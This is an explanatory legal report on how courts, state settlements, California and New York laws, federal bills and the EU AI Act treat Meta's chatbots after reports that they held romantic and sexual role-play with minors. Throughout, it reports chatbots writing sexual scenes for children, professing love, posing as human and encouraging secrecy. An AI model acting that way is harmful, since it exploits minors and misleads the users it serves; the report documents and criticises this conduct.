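Meta's position on chatbots at trial seems to have resembled its objection to the Journal's tests. The judge noted that Meta had spent considerable time showing how often adolescents get around its age checks and other safety tools. Yet he wrote that Meta "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as instructed and intended.

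He answered that it was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that adolescents and other users would interact with chatbots maliciously or mischievously, and would harm themselves or others by doing so. The chatbot terms follow directly from that conclusion.

A company that expects teenagers to lie about their age has reason to expect that some will also coax a chatbot into a sexual scene, and to design the chatbot accordingly. But the judge did not determine how many minors in New Mexico had used a chatbot this way.

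### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, shields online services from liability for what other people post. If someone posts a damaging lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote it but generally not Meta. Under the test Biedscheid used, a company has to show that it provides an online service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that someone else provided that information.

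The court first rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in May 2024, according to Hendrix. The New Mexico Department of Justice says the state had prepared for that defence by writing a complaint that targeted Meta's own conduct in designing its products, rather than suing Meta as a publisher.

In August 2026 Biedscheid agreed that the claim was about design. He found no binding precedent and relied on decisions from elsewhere. In one, a federal appeals court refused to protect Snapchat from a claim that its "Speed Filter" and reward system together encouraged dangerous behaviour. Another involved a ten-year-old who died after trying the "Blackout Challenge" shown in a video that TikTok's algorithm had promoted to the child. The appeals court in that case treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect.

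The New Mexico Department of Justice calls the ruling the first judgment to reject Meta's Section 230 defence. Other courts had already rejected that defence at earlier stages of a case. The highest court in Massachusetts did so in April 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising.

Biedscheid still thought Section 230 limited what he could order. He declined to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, autoplay or endless scrolling, partly because these determine how people see other users' posts. Torrez called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limited his office's power to protect children online, KANW (2026) reports.

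The judge did not discuss Section 230 in connection with the chatbot terms, so his ruling does not decide whether the law could cover what a company's own chatbot writes. The third part of the test is the obvious difficulty for Meta, because it is hard to name anyone else who provided the words when Meta AI writes a love scene for a teenager.

Meta could argue that the user provided the chatbot's words by asking for the scene, or that the model only recombines what other people wrote in its training data. These arguments have some force when a chatbot repeats existing text. If a user asks Meta AI to quote a public post that contains a lie, Meta is passing on someone else's words. They are much weaker when Meta's model writes a new message to a particular child. Asking for a story also doesn't make the user the author of every sentence in the reply.

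AI characters are a harder case because a member of the public supplies the name, the back story and some of the instructions. Section 230 might protect Meta for displaying a profile that presents a character as a schoolgirl, but not for the messages its model then writes as that character. The maker's instructions may heavily influence those messages, but Meta would still count as a provider of them, because the law includes anyone partly responsible for creating the information.

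Losing the protection of Section 230 would not by itself make Meta liable. A plaintiff would still have to show that Meta broke a law or breached a duty and, in most cases, that this caused harm. Meta could also invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. If a plaintiff avoids Section 230 by arguing that the chatbot's replies are Meta's own speech, Meta could agree and claim constitutional protection for them. That defence would probably be stronger for an adult's romantic fiction than for sexual role-play with a 13-year-old.

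### The prospect of an appeal

Torrez expected appeals to last for months or years and said he would press the court to order payment as quickly as possible, according to Good Morning America (2026). The August accounts of the ruling describe an appeal as expected, not as filed. In April, Meta had threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico rather than comply with changes imposed by the court, according to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026).

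An appeal could delay the chatbot ban. The five-year period began on 6 August, but it pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, which guarantees payment if it loses. The order doesn't specify whether Meta must follow the chatbot terms during the pause.

Those terms could also be easier to attack than the rest of the order. New Mexico law allows a judge to restrain harm that is happening or highly probable, and Biedscheid described the damage from social media at length, citing state health data and testimony from schools. His only finding on chatbots rested on testimony about how people can misuse them. Meta could argue that the testimony shows harm is possible but not probable. The state could reply that the judge found such misuse was to be expected, and that the ban places little burden on Meta because its own policy already forbids most of that conduct.

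### The settlement with the other states

The states sued Meta in federal court in October 2023, accusing it of designing features that drove compulsive use by children, misleading the public about the risks, and illegally collecting data from children under 13. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and the two sides settled in its second week (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). In several announcements on 26 August, the settlement was described as a proposal that still needed court approval. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it that day, according to PPC Land, and it took effect on 27 August.

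The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and provides for up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, bringing the total to roughly $18 billion. About $12 billion of the main sum is guaranteed, most of it in instalments over ten years. The other $5 billion depends mainly on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits on teenagers' use. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

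New Mexico is not a party to the settlement, and its order differs in several ways.

| | New Mexico order | Settlement with 47 states |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic or sexualised chats between minors and chatbots | Banned | No ban reported |
| Adults acting out such scenes involving a minor | Banned | No ban reported |
| Teenagers' time on Facebook and Instagram | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent changes it |
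| Checks on Meta | Reports by Meta twice a year | Independent auditor for five yearly reports |
| Duration | Five years | Five years for the initial time limits, ten for most other terms |

### What the settlement leaves out

The list of terms in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) does not mention chatbots. Neither do the Texas terms that ComplexDiscovery describes. PPC Land's much longer account of the main agreement mentions them only in the definition of the rival services whose participation could tighten the time limits. That definition excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots.

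Some of the general terms might still affect chatbots. Meta must keep teenagers in its "13+" content setting by default, and it already applies a setting of that name to Meta AI. But the reported terms concern posts, accounts and recommendations, and it is unclear from them whether this requirement also covers a chatbot's replies.

It is also unclear whether the time limits treat a conversation with a chatbot as messaging. Messaging doesn't count towards the two hours, and teenagers can still send messages between midnight and 6 a.m., when the apps are otherwise closed. If a chat with Meta AI counts as messaging, a teenager could talk to it all night without reaching any limit, even though the agreement is about compulsive use.

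The terms on age are the most likely to help. Within a year, Meta must have a system for checking users' ages, and the terms limit how many teenagers it may mistake for adults. If Meta uses another company's method, it may misclassify at most 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds. If it uses its own, the limits are 14% and 7% after one year, and 10% and 5% after two. An accredited outside tester must check the methods every year.

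The targets should extend teen protections, including those on Meta AI, to more of the teenagers who gave a false birthday. Even if Meta meets the stricter limits, 100 of every 1,000 users aged 16 or 17 could still get the adult version of Meta AI. Meta must also ask a user it took for an adult for more proof of age if the user's conduct suggests they are a teenager. Telling Meta AI "I'm 14" seems to be such conduct, but it is unclear from the reported terms whether Meta has to consider chats.

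Torrez told Gioino that he had hoped for the full strength of New Mexico's protections, including "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". He also wanted stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages. He still called the settlement historic and "real progress".

Under one clause of the settlement, if Meta agrees within two years to give another state a lower daily limit or tighter restrictions at night or during school hours, the settling states get the same terms. PPC Land's account of the clause lists only those three subjects, so a ban on chatbot romance that Meta accepted in one state would apparently apply only there, unless Meta chose to extend it.

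### What the Colorado letter reserves

In return for the payments and changes, the states gave up known and unknown claims arising from the conduct they had alleged. One exception preserves claims from state investigations into Meta products or business practices named in a letter from the Colorado attorney general, Phil Weiser, dated 25 August 2026. PPC Land reports that the letter is not attached to the agreement, so the public can't tell from the agreement which products or practices the letter names.

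The letter could plausibly concern chatbots. On the day of the settlement, Weiser said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern", according to *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026). In May 2025, attorneys general had also written to Meta about the Journal's findings. But Weiser was speaking about chatbots in general, and neither fact establishes what the letter contains.

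The states may be able to bring a claim over chatbots without relying on the letter. Their lawsuit, filed in October 2023, concerned compulsive use, misleading statements and young children's data. A state could argue that sexual role-play by a chatbot is different conduct, and that it never gave up the right to sue over it. Meta would probably answer that the old case covered its statements about safety on Facebook and Instagram, and that some claims about chatbots repeat that case. This answer would be stronger if a new claim depended heavily on what Meta had told parents about the safety of its apps.

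### The case for the settlement

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, argued that the settlement addresses the core concerns of the states' lawsuit and will change Facebook and Instagram within months. In their request for approval, published by the Oregon Department of Justice as *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), the parties call the agreement fair and the relief substantial, and say that it "directly addresses the violations alleged". The states had not sued over chatbots, so on this view the settlement did not need to cover them.

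Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer, told Gioino that child-safety advocates would naturally want more, but that in a settlement "the perfect" shouldn't be "the enemy of the good". Calvert also points out that neither side in a settlement gets everything it wanted.

The settlement has practical advantages over the New Mexico order. It protects teenagers in 47 states instead of one, and Meta has agreed to it, so the changes do not have to wait for an appeal. An independent auditor will check Meta's work and publish summaries, whereas New Mexico must rely largely on Meta's reports and the state's own enquiries. The states also avoided the risk of losing at trial and getting nothing.

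The settlement's critics reasonably object to its method as well as its scope. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said the settlement was "too focused on offering parents tools rather than restricting harmful features". New Mexico's chatbot ban, by contrast, applies whether or not a parent acts.

The settlement doesn't mention chatbots, so teenagers in states such as California and Texas still depend on Meta's own policy and any applicable state or federal law for protection from flirtatious chatbots, while those in New Mexico also have a court order, if it remains in force. The states had a good reason to settle the case they had brought, and the omission doesn't show that they considered sexual role-play with minors acceptable.

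### Other lawsuits

The settlement does not end the private cases. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC, a privacy group. They resemble the states' case and concern social media. In March 2026, the day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in one such case and awarded $6 million, PPC Land reports.

The agreement does not affect private claims, so a family who believes one of Meta's chatbots harmed their child could still sue. They would need to connect specific conversations to a specific injury. The suit against Character.AI over Sewell Setzer's death might have shown how a jury would treat such evidence, but it ended in a settlement.

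## What regulators and lawmakers did

Congress, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission questioned Meta about its chatbots in 2025. From 2027, new laws in New York and California will forbid most of the chatbot behavior that the Journal's reporters found when they posed as minors. Under both laws, an adult who has proved their age can still act out a romance with a character presented as a schoolchild.

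### Letters and inquiries

The first letters, in spring 2025, responded to the Journal's investigation. Reuters' report on Meta's content standards that August prompted a second round.

Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an inquiry into the standards on 15 August 2025, the day after the report appeared. On 16 September his subcommittee heard from parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths or injuries. Six weeks later Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots.

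Markey, a Democratic senator, wrote to Zuckerberg on 8 September. Unlike a subpoena, his letter did not oblige Meta to answer. He asked the company to keep minors away from all its chatbots until it could show that the chatbots did not endanger children's privacy and safety. Meta removed its AI characters for teenagers in 2026, which met only part of this request. Markey also asked Meta to stop training its models on teenagers' conversations, a practice the company had told him in 2023 was "imperative".

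On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and about a dozen other AI companies. They cited the Reuters report and warned that conduct that would be unlawful for a person is not excusable just because a machine does it. Attorneys general can act on such a warning without a new law because they enforce their states' consumer protection statutes. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states used those statutes to sue OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. That lawsuit does not concern Meta's chatbots.

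On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent orders to Alphabet, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the company that owns Character.AI. The commission asked how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, approve characters, enforce age limits and make money from users' attention. The companies must answer, but the orders begin a study and do not accuse them of breaking the law. Such studies can take years; the commission's study of social media and video services began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024.

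### California's first law and the bill its governor vetoed

In September 2025, California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots, SB 243 and the stricter AB 1064 (Bloomberg Government, *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October.

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user over several conversations and meet the user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol for users of any age who mention suicide or self-harm. *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI* (Nguyễn, 2025) describes the law's best-known rule for minors, a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human.

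The law's duties towards minors apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor. Its rule on sexual content is also narrow, requiring reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. A written role-play may do neither, because Meta AI can describe a sexual scene between its character and one played by a 13-year-old without telling the child to do anything in real life. A court might read the rule more broadly, but the text does not clearly forbid the sexual role-play that was the Journal's central finding.

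Users whom a violation harms can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus lawyers' fees, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*.

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a child a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, including sexually explicit interactions with the child. Newsom said restrictions this broad might unintentionally shut minors out of such products altogether. His objection has a technical basis, because training can't rule out a bad reply, so a cautious company might have concluded that no chatbot built on a language model met the standard.

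### California's second law

The legislature tried again in 2026 with SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family blames ChatGPT. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the law builds on both of the 2025 bills and passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it on 10 September, as Lecher (2026) reported that day in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, though some coverage dates the law to October 2026.

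GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text, which requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent forbidden replies, so a single failure does not automatically break the law. This avoids the problem that caused AB 1064 to fail.

The law covers companion chatbots, as SB 243 defines them. AI characters plainly fit that definition. Meta AI probably does too, since users can also keep up a friendship with a general assistant, and legislators named the law after a boy who had used one, ChatGPT.

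To determine a user's age, a company can use the age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, with another method required by state law as a fallback. It can also skip the age check and give every user the child protections.

The chatbot must not engage in obscene matter with a child or be "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". The second rule is more useful because a flirtatious scene might not meet the strict legal definition of obscenity. Companies must also prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human and from encouraging a child to hide their use of it.

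By default, a child may use a company's companion chatbots for at most one hour per session and two hours a day. Notifications and most memory of earlier conversations are also off by default. Only a parent can change these settings.

**Who can sue.** Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress. A 14-year-old who was not seriously distressed by a sexual role-play would probably have no claim, though prosecutors could still act.

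The new law may itself leave a gap in the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. But its own rules on what a chatbot may say to a child don't begin until 1 July 2027. Read literally, the law would leave California with neither set of rules for those six months. Companies could keep their present safeguards in the meantime, and other laws would still apply.

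### New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that the state Assembly had passed the bill unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups.

The law covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026), which almost certainly includes Meta AI. It exempts tools such as customer service bots that cannot respond on other topics, and systems that businesses use internally.

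It also treats age more strictly than California's law does. A company may not offer a user any of 12 "unsafe" features until it has established by an approved method that the user is not a minor. The company can accept a user's word that they are under 18 but not that they are an adult, so a birthday typed in at sign-up is not enough to unlock the features.

The 12 features include replies that describe sexually explicit conduct or encourage secrecy about the chatbot. The list does not name romance, but a chatbot may not claim or imply a personal relationship with the user, or suggest that it is a human character, real or fictional. Those two rules would cover the declarations of love in Meta's old standards and the role-plays in John Cena's voice.

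Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and algorithms trained on that data. The law does not specify how to count violations. If a chatbot sends one teenager 20 sexual messages, the maximum penalty could be $25,000 if the conversation counts as one violation, or $500,000 if each message does.

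### The GUARD Act and other federal bills

The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May. To become law, it would still need to pass both chambers and be signed by the president.

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), in the version the committee approved, has two main parts. The first would ban "AI companions" for minors, meaning chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or emotional interaction by showing affection, encouraging emotional disclosures, or keeping a persona. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, for example with an identity document or age information from a bank. The committee limited the age checks to companions,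 while the original bill would have required them for nearly every chatbot.

The second part creates a criminal offence and covers chatbots in general. A company could be fined up to $250,000 for releasing a chatbot if it knew or recklessly disregarded the fact that the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or describes such conduct to them erotically. Prosecutors would not need to show that the company knew a particular user's age. Internal warnings like those Meta's staff wrote in 2024 would be obvious evidence in such a case.

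The federal attorney general could seek fines, while state attorneys general could ask a court to stop violations of the ban and the age-check requirement. The bill gives families no right to sue.

Other bills overlap with it, and the two parties have not settled on a text. Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed a bipartisan bill in July 2026 to forbid chatbots from interacting romantically with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The House passed a package of online safety measures for children in June, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported. In August a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals, including measures on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate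 Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### The European Union's approach

The European Union's AI Act already covers text chatbots. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, if the aim or effect is to distort that person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The prohibition applies both to companies that supply such systems and to companies that use them, whether or not they knew a user's age. National authorities enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone can complain to those authorities, but the Act does not create a right to damages.

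The American laws forbid particular replies to minors, whereas a European authority would have to link the chatbot's conduct to a change in the child's behaviour and to significant harm. That would be difficult to show for one flirtatious conversation, because there is little research on children and romantic chatbots. It would be easier to show if a chatbot persuaded a child to go and meet someone.

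### Which of the Journal's findings would be unlawful

None of these American measures existed when the Journal ran its tests. The table shows how they would apply to the same conversations if the tester in situations A, B and C had been a real minor.

| Law and status | A: teen account, Meta AI | B: adult account, user says they are a minor | C: teen account, AI character | D: adult, character presented as a minor |
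|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force | Sexual images and direct urging; written role-play unclear | Same as A, but only if Meta "knows" the user is a minor | Same as A | No |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, including romance | Yes, unless Meta has properly checked the user's age | Yes, including romance | Only if Meta has not checked the adult's age |
| California SB 1119, from 1 July 2027 | Yes, including romance, if Meta lacks reasonable safeguards | Unclear | Yes, including romance, if Meta lacks reasonable safeguards | No |
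| GUARD Act, not passed | Sexual scenes, if Meta knew or was reckless; romance only if Meta AI counts as a companion | Same as A | Yes; minors could not use most characters at all | No |
| EU AI Act, in force | Only if significant harm is likely | Same as A | Same as A | No |

Situation B, in which a 14-year-old uses a phone her father set up for himself, shows the clearest difference between the two states. In California, the phone may report an adult's age, and Meta could argue that relying on it was reasonable even after she wrote "I'm 14". Her lawyers could reply that SB 1119 requires companies to publish how they identify users who are likely to be children, so legislators expected more than a signal from the phone. The law does not specify whether a statement in a chat must count. In New York, Meta would first need an approved check that she was an adult. If she passed it, the dispute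 would be over whether her message gave Meta actual knowledge of her age.

Almost none of these measures cover Situation D, because legislators wrote the laws to protect minors who use chatbots. The exception is the New Mexico court order, which also forbids adults in that state from simulating such scenes with Meta's chatbots.

By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. A conversation that is lawful in one state may therefore be unlawful in another.

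### Objections to the laws

#### Free speech

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to hold that they are. If they are protected, the rules on sexual content are the easiest part of these laws to defend. Since 1968 the Supreme Court has allowed states to keep sexual material from minors, and in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check users' ages. But in 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, ruling that states have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter.

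That precedent is a greater threat to New York's rules on opinions and flattery. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several categories are so broad or undefined that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a 15-year-old asks whether her poem is good, an honest "yes" might count as an opinion, flattery or neither.

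The ban on human characters raises a similar problem. Read literally, it would stop a chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln for a history student, which has nothing to do with sexual role-play. Both states' laws let courts strike down one provision and keep the rest, so the rules on sexual content could survive even if a court rejected the others.

The same day he signed SB 1119, Newsom signed a separate bill on addictive social media. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged him to veto that bill on free-speech grounds.

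#### Age checks for everyone

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a technology policy institute, Ambrose (2026) argues that lawmakers are copying methods such as age verification that had already proved ineffective for social media. Identifying minors also requires a company to learn something about adults, who may reasonably not want to hand over a passport to talk to a chatbot about an illness or a marriage.

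How much privacy users give up depends on the law. New York requires companies to offer more than one method of checking age, at least one of which must avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the information afterwards, with exceptions for legal requirements. California's main method passes on an age bracket, which reveals much less than a birth date. The GUARD Act would be the most intrusive, because it would require everyone to prove they are adults before using an AI companion and repeat the check periodically.

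A company in California can avoid these age checks by giving every user the child protections. Adults would then lose romantic role-play, so a company that wants to keep offering it to them has to check users' ages.

#### Loss of useful support

The laws could also deprive teenagers of chatbots that help them. Ambrose prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards to measures that cut children off from useful tools. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of New York's bill covered tutoring, language-learning and accessibility software. The final law still defines chatbots broadly, and a tutoring chatbot that can discuss any subject may not qualify for an exemption.

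New York's rule on chatbot memory could harm some of the children it is meant to protect. A chatbot may not use health or personal information that a user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. If a girl says on Monday that she has stopped eating and asks on Wednesday for low-calorie recipes, the chatbot must ignore what she said earlier. But the rule would also have stopped Meta AI from reminding a Common Sense Media tester of earlier weight-loss goals. California handled this better by restricting memory with an exception for information needed for a child's safety. Its law also lets chatbots give children age-appropriate information about abuse.

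This is a serious objection to the GUARD Act, which would take all AI companions away from minors, including those some teenagers use to practise social skills. It applies much less to a ban on sexual and romantic role-play, because a chatbot can help a shy 14-year-old rehearse a conversation, or answer her questions about sex, without pretending to be her boyfriend.

Companies' arguments about useful products also serve their own interests. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. A wide exemption for general assistants would especially benefit Meta, because some of the Journal's worst findings involved Meta AI. OpenAI, however, supported SB 1119, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to a California Legislature analysis.

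#### Conflict with federal law

Companies would rather follow one national rule than dozens of state ones. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills introduced by August 2026, and Meta must already check ages differently in New York and California. A federal law would also protect children in states that have passed no such law.

Congress could override the state laws without replacing their protections. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September 2026 Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. A general duty of care might not forbid a chatbot from flirting with a 13-year-old as plainly as California's law does.

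Federal action would not necessarily override state laws. The GUARD Act would preserve any state law that protects users at least as well. In his December 2025 order against state AI regulation, President Trump also called for a federal law that would not override state protections for children. Whether New York's and California's laws survive may therefore depend on how Congress words that exception and whether courts accept that rules about flattery, memory and age checks all count as child protection.
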